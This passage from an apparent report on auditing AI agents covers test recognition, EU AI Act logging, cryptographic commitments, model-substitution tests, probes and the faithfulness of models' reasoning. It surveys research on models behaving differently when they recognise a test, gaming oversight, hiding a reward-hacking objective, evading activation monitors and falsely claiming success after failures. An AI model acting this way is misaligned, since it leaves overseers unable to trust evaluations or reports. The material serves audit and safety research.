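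Other proposals require the forecaster to put something at stake. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) have the forecaster name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes, and examines who would accept it.

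An auditor will probably find it easiest to compare the agent with a rival forecaster. The alarm described earlier rings for most fraudulent claims and few honest ones. An agent that ignores it and always says 10% is perfectly calibrated. But if a rival says 47% after an alarm and 2.4% otherwise, the auditor can check the claims the rival put at 47% and find that nearly half are fraudulent, though the agent said 10% for these too. By the earlier formula for sample size, about 41 claims, counting those with and without an alarm, would typically be enough to make the outcomes 100 times as probable under the rival's forecasts as under the agent's.

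This works only if the rival knows something that the agent doesn't. Two forecasters who both ignore the alarm will look equally good.

### When the agent recognises a test

An agent can also adapt its conduct to the audit. Its history includes any sign that the situation is a test, so even without a plan to deceive, it may follow its stated rule when a claim looks like a probe and a different rule when the claim looks ordinary.

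Language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it inside six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to find a pattern of internal activity that separates the two situations. They then checked whether the pattern also separated real users' messages from questions in a published honesty test. At each model's best layer, it scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. Some of this separation may reflect differences in style or topic, since test questions don't read much like ordinary messages.

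At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions did not mention being tested, and the internal signal poorly predicted which answers did. So if a model's written reasoning never mentions a test, an auditor cannot assume that the model took the probe for an ordinary case. The problem may grow as models get larger. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that internal recognition of tests increased steadily with size across 15 models.

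The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. When researchers removed passages about being tested from models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common, according to a talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this made the model more likely to misbehave in some situations designed to tempt it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, and that Anthropic concluded test awareness explained only part of the improvement.

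Other experiments found little or no effect. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents represented five employees whose interests conflicted. In the runs with open-weight models, 90 of the 350 agents wrote something suggesting they suspected a test. Among the agents representing two of the employees, those that suspected a test deceived others about as often as those that didn't. With so few suspicious agents, spread over seven models, the study could have missed a moderate effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites further work in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

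Simply comparing runs where a model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't can mislead. In an experiment described in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), researchers deleted a model's remark about being tested and let the model continue. The runs where it raised the idea again had a substantially different refusal rate from the rest. The two groups probably differed in other ways too, so the remark itself may not have caused the difference.

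Developers have started to distinguish between a model recognizing a test and acting on that recognition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It reserves "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. The card also says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so counts based on written reasoning may miss more cases than before. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

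### From audited to ordinary conduct

The earlier limit of one breach in 1,000 after 3,000 clean cases can be far too low if the cases are all probes. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of them and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only the other 300 are evidence of its ordinary conduct, so the limit rises to one in 100. If the agent recognises every probe, the results set no limit. The auditor usually doesn't know what share the agent recognised, and can't work it out from the agent's failure to mention tests.

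Ordinary log entries can help, provided the agent had no sign that anyone would audit them. Suppose the agent sends 100 of 500 probes to a person but only 50 of 500 ordinary claims of the same kind. A gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 times. The auditor would then know that the probes don't represent the agent's ordinary conduct, without finding out what the agent recognised.

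If the two rates are about equal, the auditor has some reason to trust the probes, but only for the kinds of claim that occur in both sets. Auditors need probes most for situations missing from the log, where they have no ordinary conduct to compare.

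## What can an auditor compel the agent or its operator to reveal?

An auditor who finds gaps in the log can ask for fuller logs, the agent's instructions, its settings and the model's weights. These already exist, so someone can hand them over. An explanation of why the agent refused a particular claim usually doesn't exist until somebody asks for it. The operator then has to write one or have the agent write one, and the auditor has to test that explanation too.

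An auditor can compare an existing file with copies and fingerprints made before the dispute. If the operator writes an explanation in April for a payment made in March, the auditor has no earlier version to compare it with.

Nobody can compel the agent itself. Software has no legal duties and no money to lose, so an order to an agent is just another prompt. The duties fall on companies, which in the refund example include the shop that runs the agent and the laboratory that developed the language model.

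| Item | Who usually holds it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The shop | What the agent received and did | Anything the log omits |
| Instructions, settings and tool permissions | The shop | What the shop told the agent to do and allowed it to do | What the agent did |
| Model weights | The laboratory | How the model responds to any input | Whether this model handled the March claims |
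| Training records | The laboratory | What behaviour the laboratory rewarded | Whether the model learned it |
| Explanation on request | Nobody, until someone writes it | What the operator is willing to assert | Whether it is true |

In the external-email case of Zhao and colleagues, the configuration includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although its job involves only one outside lawyer. From the configuration alone, the auditor can tell that the agent was able to email a journalist, but not whether it did or whether anyone approved, and so can't settle the claim about March.

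### Logs under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duty to these dates.

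Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match. They don't have to include the system's reasons.

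*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls won't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which these logs don't capture. Courts don't have to accept this reading, but if they did, auditors would have considerably more evidence to examine.

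The duty probably does not apply to the refund agent. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess creditworthiness but excludes those used to detect financial fraud.

For systems that fall under the duty, Article 21 lets a competent authority demand documents from the provider, along with any logs "under their control". A software company whose customers store their own logs may have none to give. Under Article 74, the authority can obtain source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system conforms, and only after it has exhausted tests based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient.

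### What the Commission can demand from model developers

The European Commission has had stronger powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 allows it to request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance, so it can obtain new explanations as well as existing files. The provider must supply what it requests and remains responsible if its lawyers send an incomplete or misleading answer.

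If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a large-scale risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what access it may demand, including:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation
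- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees

With this access, an evaluator could reset the agent between the paired postcode claims, which an outsider usually can't do.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. This makes it harder for the provider to recognise test cases and prepare for them. But it leaves the Commission with the only full record of what its evaluators did, which could be a problem if the provider disputes the result.

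According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies and noted that a request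 doesn't establish a violation.

Although the requests were titled "Simple request for information", Article 91, which covers AI *models*, makes no exception for companies that don't reply. Mondaq explains that there is such an exception for simple requests about certain AI *systems*, where the AI Office can fine a company for a misleading reply but not for failing to reply.

The difference between models and systems also determines who could investigate the refund agent. If one company developed both the agent and its underlying model, the AI Office would supervise both, and could inspect the company's premises and interview people there. If the shop built its own agent on another company's model, a national authority would usually be responsible for the agent. The Commission could examine the model, but only to enforce the AI Act, not to find out whether the shop refuses claims without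 receipts.

A regulator also needs enough staff to use its formal powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the preferred first step, with formal powers used when discussion isn't sufficient.

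### A customer's right to an explanation

A private auditor has none of these powers and depends on a contract or a court order. In the EU, data-protection law entitles customers themselves to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

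The last kind of explanation is useful to an auditor because it implies a testable prediction. If the shop says "we would have paid if your account had been a year old", the auditor can submit the same claim from an account that is at least a year old.

The court also held that a company can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. The company has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The customer may never see the secret part. The right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a refused $40 refund might not qualify.

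### Access that companies volunteer

Before August 2026, the European Commission could get access to advanced models only if their developers agreed to give it. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but had not yet begun discussing access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

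In September, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was building its own secure test environments around the same time and was in close contact with both companies about them.

An evaluator who works inside a company could learn things that a single evaluation would miss, such as which version of a model ran on a given day. But the company can choose the evaluator, restrict what they see and end their access. Under the EU regulation, the Commission sets the level of access and the deadline. It must also consider any contracts an expert has had with model providers over at least the past 12 months. A voluntary scheme would be more convincing with similar rules, particularly about who pays the evaluator.

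### Committing to a model without revealing it

Operators have legitimate reasons to keep a model private, since competitors could copy it and fraudsters could learn to evade it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposes a way to check such systems without full disclosure. The operator commits to its decision rule in advance and later proves that each decision followed from it.

The simplest commitment is a hash. In February, the operator puts the agent's weights, instructions, tool definitions and settings into one file, adds a long random number and publishes the file's hash. In April, the operator gives the file to the auditor, who recomputes the hash. There is no known way to find a different file with the same hash, so the operator can't substitute one.

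Without the random number, anyone who knew everything in the file except the fraud threshold could work it out by hashing a version with each threshold from 1% to 100% and seeing which hash matched.

The operator also has to decide what belongs in the file. If it leaves out the agent's instructions, it can change them without changing the hash. Including irrelevant material can make the hash change when nothing important has. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, an early version of the training record hashed a label that had no effect on training, so identical training runs could have different hashes. The fix was to hash only the parts that mattered.

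### Proving that a payment followed a secret rule

A hash helps only if the operator eventually discloses the file. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose that a small program scores $90 claims for the agent. It gives w₁ points if the customer's account is new and w₂ points for each earlier refund that year, and the agent pays if the total is 15 or less. The operator keeps the weights secret, but they are 6 and 4. The log shows that the agent paid a claim from a new account with two earlier refunds. The total was 6 + 2 × 4 = 14, so the payment followed the rule. The operator can prove this without revealing the weights or the total:

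1. In February, it publishes two commitments, C₁ = g^(w₁) × h^(r₁) and C₂ = g^(w₂) × h^(r₂). Here g and h are public elements of a large mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. The random numbers r₁ and r₂ hide the weights.
2. In April, the auditor combines the commitments using the facts in the log: C₁ × C₂² = g^(w₁ + 2w₂) × h^(r₁ + 2r₂). The result is a commitment to 14, although the auditor can't read that number.
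3. The whole numbers from 0 to 15 are exactly those that fit into four binary digits, and 14 is 1110. The operator commits to each digit separately as B₃, B₂, B₁ and B₀. It chooses their random numbers so that B₃⁸ × B₂⁴ × B₁² × B₀ equals the auditor's result from step 2, which the auditor checks.
4. The operator proves that each B contains either 0 or 1. The total must then be between 0 and 15, so the agent was right to pay.

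Step 4 needs a way to prove knowledge of a secret number without revealing it. If B contains 0, it is a power of h, and if B contains 1, then B/g is a power of h. Call whichever one applies D, and let ρ be the power, so that D = h^ρ. Claus Schnorr devised the standard proof in 1989. The operator picks a random number k and sends A = h^k. The auditor replies with a random number c. The operator then sends z = k + cρ, and the auditor checks that

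h^z = A × D^c.

Anyone who could answer two different values of c for the same A could calculate ρ by dividing the difference between the answers by the difference between the values of c. An operator who doesn't know ρ can therefore prepare for at most one value of c, and there are too many possible values to guess the right one. The auditor learns nothing about ρ, because anyone could produce a valid-looking exchange without knowing ρ by choosing c and z first and then calculating A.

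The operator must also hide whether the digit is 0 or 1. It runs the exchange for B and B/g at the same time, answering one honestly and faking the other. The two values of c must add up to a number that the auditor picks after seeing both values of A, so the operator can choose only one value of c in advance. If B contained anything other than 0 or 1, the operator would have to fake both exchanges and would fail.

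If the true total had been 18, four binary digits couldn't represent it, and the operator couldn't complete the proof. In practice, a hash of the operator's first messages replaces the auditor's random number, so the operator can publish the whole proof and anyone can check it later.

Random decisions need one more step, which Kroll and colleagues also considered. For the one-in-five rule, the operator could commit to a secret number in February, and the auditor could then announce a second number. The agent hashes both numbers with each claim's number and sends the claim for review if the result falls in the lowest fifth of possible values. Neither side can rig the draws, as long as the operator can't choose the claim numbers.

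### What proofs cost

A neural network multiplies secret numbers by other secret numbers, millions or billions of times, so proofs about it require more elaborate systems. *ExpProof* (2025), by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, produced proofs about small neural networks in at most about a minute and a half, and checking one took about 0.12 seconds. Language models are much larger, but *zkGPT* (2025) reported proofs for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. *zkLLM* (2024) reported proofs for models with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with each proof smaller than 200 kilobytes.

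Proofs for 10,000 refund decisions, at 15 minutes each, would take one machine about 104 days. The auditor could instead choose 300 decisions at random after the operator has committed to the model and the log. Those proofs would take about three days and have a 95% chance of catching an agent that departed from the committed model in 1% of cases. The leading commercial models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters, so their proofs would take longer.

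These systems also calculate with whole numbers, while language models normally use rounded decimals. The proof may therefore cover a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the action. The difference rarely matters when the model scores one action far above the rest, but it could change the result when the top actions score almost equally.

### Why a valid proof doesn't establish the reason

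In the points example, the stated rule is the program, so the proof also confirms how the agent decided. With a language model, the stated rule and the program are different, so the proof confirms less. A valid proof shows that the committed model produced both its written reasoning and the payment from the logged inputs, but it does not show whether the reasoning led to the payment.

*ExpProof* tries to improve explanations by adding a proof of how the operator calculated them. It uses LIME, a common method that makes many small changes to a case, sees how the model responds and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might show that the account's age mattered most. An operator could choose changes that make the decision look innocent. The proof prevents this by showing that the operator ran the agreed procedure on the committed model. The formula is only an approximation, though,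 and can be wrong even if the operator calculated it honestly.

The operator could also alter the inputs. If it removed a customer's receipt from the log before making the proof, the committed model might correctly refuse the altered claim. The proof would still be valid, and only a record from a second source, such as the upload server, could reveal the missing receipt.

### Re-running the model on the logged claims

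The auditor's job is much simpler if the operator is willing to hand over its model. The auditor can then check the file's hash, run the model on the logged inputs and compare its actions with those in the log.

Outputs can differ even when the operator supplied the right model, because computers round numbers and the rounding can depend on how many other requests they are processing at once. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked one model the same question 1,000 times, with the setting that should remove randomness, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the relevant calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

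An auditor can allow for small differences by using probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text, so the auditor can feed it the logged history and calculate how likely it was to produce the logged action. If the disclosed model gives each of ten logged payments a 20% chance, the chance of all ten is about one in 10 million, which is too low for rounding errors to explain.

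Matching actions are weaker evidence, because another model might have made the same choices. If a cheaper model makes the same decision as the disclosed one on 95% of claims, the chance that it would match on 100 claims in a row is 0.6%. But if the two always match on ordinary claims, the auditor needs harder cases to tell them apart.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* includes a large test that replayed the environment, not the model. The study trained eight small networks on each of two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm. Its checker restarted the simulator from the recorded starting point, repeated the recorded actions and compared the results. All of the roughly 2.9 million checks matched exactly. In a separate test, the study altered one reward in a copy of a log, and the checker rejected the copy at the first step.

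For the refund agent, this would be like confirming that the bank sends $90 when it receives an instruction to send $90. That check supports the record of what happened but doesn't identify which model gave the instruction. The study also didn't test whether replay works on different hardware.

Another of its results shows why an auditor should compare two models' actions and not just summaries of their behavior. Simple rules extracted from two of the pole-balancing networks covered 77 of the same situations and gave the same action in every one. Yet on 10,000 new states, the networks themselves chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. Always predicting each network's most common action would have been right 51.3% of the time.

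### Identifying a model by its use of tools

Sometimes the auditor can only send requests to a service whose operator claims it runs a particular model. The operator might have switched to a cheaper model, compressed the original to save money or added hidden instructions. *AgentProv* (2026) tests for a substitution by examining which tools the model calls.

Earlier tests compared the text that models write, which works poorly for agents because many services discard that text when the model calls a tool. Hidden instructions can also change a model's writing so much that an honest provider fails the test. *AgentProv* relies on the idea that recent training builds habits of tool use into the weights, and that the surrounding instructions have little effect on those habits.

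The auditor gives the same situations to the service and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, and records how often each one calls each tool. The test measures the distance between the two patterns with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. In its simplest form for categories, this is

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …,

where p₁ and q₁ are the shares of calls that the two models make to the first tool, and so on. Suppose the trusted copy searches 60% of the time, pays 30% and asks a question 10%, while the service's shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The distance is 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.08. A permutation test, like the one for websites' adverts, then determines whether chance could explain a distance that large.

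The *AgentProv* test caught every substitution in 630 pairs of models, but the pairs are probably not independent trials, since 36 models would give exactly 630 pairs. When an honest provider had added hidden instructions, the test wrongly reported a substitution 7% of the time, compared with 67% and 53% for two text-based tests.

If cheating is rare, a 7% error rate can make most of the test's positive results false. Suppose that 5 of 100 services use a substitute and the other 95 are honest but add hidden instructions. The test would correctly flag the 5 and wrongly flag 6 or 7 others. An auditor should therefore treat a positive result as grounds for requesting the model file or the provider's records.

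Because the test tolerates hidden instructions, it could also miss an instruction to refuse every southern claim, which might leave the model's general tool habits intact. To support the claim "the deployed agent is the one we documented", Zhao and colleagues would require records that identify the model, the tool definitions and each control, such as an approval step, and show that these match the versions in force. Like any questioning of a live service, the test can't establish which model handled the March claims.

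### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to the weights can study the model's internal activity as it processes a claim. A common tool is a probe, which here means a small classifier that detects a pattern in this activity, rather than a test case as in earlier sections. An auditor could train a probe to detect whether the model treats a claim as suspicious, and then look for payments where the model wrote "low risk" but its internal activity resembled that for suspicious claims.

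Finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model used it. A classifier might be able to read the postcode from the model's activity just because the postcode was in the input. To test whether the model used it, the auditor can run the model on a northern and a southern claim, copy the part of the activity that carries the postcode from one run to the other, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, that activity affects the decision, but the auditor still has to check that the copied part didn't carry other information too.

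In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much auditors benefit from deeper access to a model. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only question the model and failed. The experiment doesn't show how much access to the weights helped on its own, because the training data also contained useful evidence.

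Classifiers can detect dishonesty well in the conditions they were built for. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in their tests, using a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary messages. But if only 10 of 10,000 messages are deceptive, that threshold produces about ten false alarms for each real case. Goldowsky-Dill's team considered the performance too weak for a robust defence. Goyal and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

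These classifiers can also fail if someone tries to defeat them. Luke Bailey and colleagues, in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), searched for inputs that would make a model misbehave while its internal activity looked normal. In some tests, the classifier went from catching 100% of harmful responses to catching none, while the attacks still succeeded 90% of the time. An operator that knows which classifier the auditor will use could train its model to pass, so the auditor should build the classifier after the operator has committed to the weights.

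## How well do language models' accounts match what they do?

An auditor without access to a model's weights can still read the reasons, decisions and reports that the agent writes as it works. These can fail to match what happened in at least four ways.

| What the auditor compares | How the refund agent might fail |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and conclusion | It estimates a 30% chance of fraud, restates its limit of one in six, and concludes that it should pay |
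| Conclusion and action | It concludes that a person should review the claim, then pays it |
| Stated reason and actual influence | It says it reviewed a claim because the photo was blurred, but it would have paid the same claim from another postcode |
| Reported action and action taken | It tells the customer that it sent $40, but it sent nothing |

### Poker players that break their own rule

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker, where a program can calculate what a simple betting rule requires. Wang's rule compares equity, the player's chance of winning the hand, with the pot odds, the price of staying in divided by the size of the pot after paying. A player who must pay 10 chips to stay in a pot of 30 has pot odds of 10/40, or 0.25, so paying breaks even at a 25% chance of winning. The rule is to fold if equity is below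 the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means paying to stay in.

In one run of 50 hands, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write its two estimates, the rule and its decision before acting. Of its 791 decisions, 60.6% matched the rule as applied to simulated equity. Bad estimates caused 19% of the errors that Wang could interpret, and another 16% were close calls. In the remaining 65%, the model wrote plausible numbers and the correct rule, then a decision that didn't follow from them.

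For example, the model once estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25. It correctly calculated that it should raise if its equity was above 0.30, but then judged that 0.42 was not significantly above 0.30 and called. In 97% of these cases, the rule required a raise and the model did something more cautious. Its equity estimate exceeded the threshold by an average of 0.22, so arithmetic errors are an unlikely explanation.

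The rule is crude, and the model may have played good poker by being cautious. Its account was still wrong, because it followed a different rule from the one it wrote.

Wang also reports that putting the rule in the players' instructions didn't help. Players with these instructions matched the reference rule in 49% to 55% of decisions, at or near the lowest rate for each of the three models in the study. This evidence is weak because the instructions let a player "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference often required a raise, so a player could call as its instructions allowed and still be counted as breaking the rule.

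The models' conclusions matched their actions much better. When players wrote their decision on a labelled line, the action differed from it in 0.3% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.0% for DeepSeek-v4-pro. When a program looked for phrases such as "should raise" in the reasoning, the apparent mismatch rates were 26.4%, 22.0% and 33.3%, respectively. Players often mention several actions before choosing one, and the program picked the wrong one. An auditor can avoid this error by having the operator require a labelled decision line in the log.

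The labelled line is an easy test, though, because the model writes its action immediately afterwards in the same reply. An agent that decides in the morning to send a customer's claims for review, and receives that customer's next claim in the afternoon, has more opportunity to act against that decision.

### Removing the stated reasons

An experimenter can test whether a stated reason influenced an agent by removing the reason and running the agent again. Aditya and Gerson did this in 2026 in experiments on "model incrimination", their term for working out whether a model that did something alarming had a bad motive or was just confused.

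In one experiment, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, had to improve an email asking investors for money. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the company's product to monitor ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning about this to the email.

The researchers had the model write a note justifying each edit, and a second model identified the motives in the notes. Separately, they changed the files to weaken one motive at a time. For example, they weakened the ethical motive by having the product track vehicles instead of people.

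| Motive | Notes that cited it when Kimi warned investors | Runs with a warning after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | 100% | 54% |
| Complying with the law | 97% | 56% |
| Ethics | 84% | 35% |

Ethics had the largest effect, although Kimi cited it least often in its notes. The motives in the notes were real, since weakening any of the three reduced the warnings, but the notes didn't show which mattered most. When the researchers asked Kimi to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which agrees with the experiments. An auditor may therefore learn more by asking an agent to rank its reasons than by asking it to list them.

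Removing one factor at a time can also miss a real cause. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the warnings only from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. After the researchers had removed most of the other reasons, the same move reduced them from 19% to 3%. Any of several reasons was probably enough to prompt a warning, so removing one made little difference while the others remained. An auditor who swaps postcodes could likewise miss their effect if the refund agent reviews any claim with a suspicious postcode or surname.

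Kimi's warnings also depended on the recipient. It included one in 88% of emails to the company's board, but in only 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. An auditor who had read that the model acted on ethical grounds would not have predicted this. But when the researchers asked why it had wanted to warn investors in particular, and gave it a choice of answers, it chose protecting the recipient all 70 times, which fits the pattern of warnings.

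### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers at Anthropic used a simpler test in 2025. They gave a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion about the answer. If the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

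Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the hint in 39.7% of its influenced answers and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, with the other models in between. When the hint was a user's opinion, the models mentioned it only 53.9% of the time. A model's family and training predicted how often it mentioned the hints better than its size did.

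Newer models therefore seem to do better than the two from 2025, but the comparison is rough. Even on the same 10,276 cases, Young got rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points depending on how mentioning a hint was judged.

A log that keeps only final answers would lose most of the models' acknowledgements of the hint. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the influenced cases had an acknowledgement in the reasoning, but only 28.6% had one in the final answer. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

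The test has two weaknesses. As with paired claims, a changed answer may be due to chance, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should allow for this instead of relying on single runs. The test also becomes less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores hints has no use of them to report. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the "vanishing signal problem". They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluations of whether a model's reasoning is faithful.

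### Claims of success after a failure

A false report of an action is the easiest mismatch to prove, because an auditor needs only a record of what happened. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop, although it had no tool for running code.

It is harder to know whether a model that reports honestly today will still do so after the developer retrains it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on an arithmetic game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3, 5 and 7 can reach 24 with 3 × 7 + 5 − 2. The model had already learned to admit failed attempts. The researchers then rewarded it only for correct solutions, and repeated this training 20 times with different random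 seeds.

The 20 resulting models were about equally good at the game, solving 34% to 49% of the problems, but they admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. When they didn't admit a failure, they either falsely claimed success (9% to 28% of all failures) or said nothing about it. Among 19 models with 7 billion parameters, false claims of success ranged from 2% to 59%, although these models also differed more in skill.

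In one experiment, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly affects rounding. Across six versions, the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 19% to 85%, probably because the training neither required nor discouraged admissions. The phrase "Thanks for the question" was just as unstable when nothing determined its use, appearing in between 0% and 90% of replies. When the researchers taught the model to use the phrase only after a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 final models followed this rule perfectly.

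An auditor should therefore test an agent's reporting again after each retraining, even if its task scores haven't changed. Most of these models were far smaller than commercial ones, but a 32-billion-parameter model instructed to report failures also varied widely, reporting between 6% and 63% of them by a conservative count.

A model that doesn't mention a failure isn't necessarily hiding it. Feng and colleagues couldn't tell whether a silent model had missed its mistake or had noticed it without mentioning it. Inserting the paragraph break that normally came before an admission made admissions more common, so some of the silence may have been due more to format than to dishonesty.

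### Asking a model for the weights behind its choices

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked for an account precise enough to score. They invented 100 characters, each of whom repeatedly chose between two things of one type. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A character always preferred the option whose attributes, multiplied by their weights, added up to the higher total.

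The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. This method assumes that the chance of choosing option A over option B is

1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ))),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the options' values for attribute i and βᵢ is the weight on that attribute. If light has a weight of 2 and quiet a weight of 1, and condo A has 0.5 more light but 0.4 less quiet, the sum is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the chance of choosing A is about 65%. The regression finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

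In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute for each character. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't work out the answers from them. The researchers asked ten times per character and averaged the answers.

They then trained the models to report weights accurately by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, and tested the models on the other half. They also ran the test on 100 new characters with no trained weights, so the models had to rely on their own estimates of what each character would like.

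| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Characters' weights and weights estimated from the models' choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported and estimated weights, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reported and estimated weights, after it | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reported and estimated weights for new characters, before it | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reported and estimated weights for new characters, after it | 0.71 | 0.70 |

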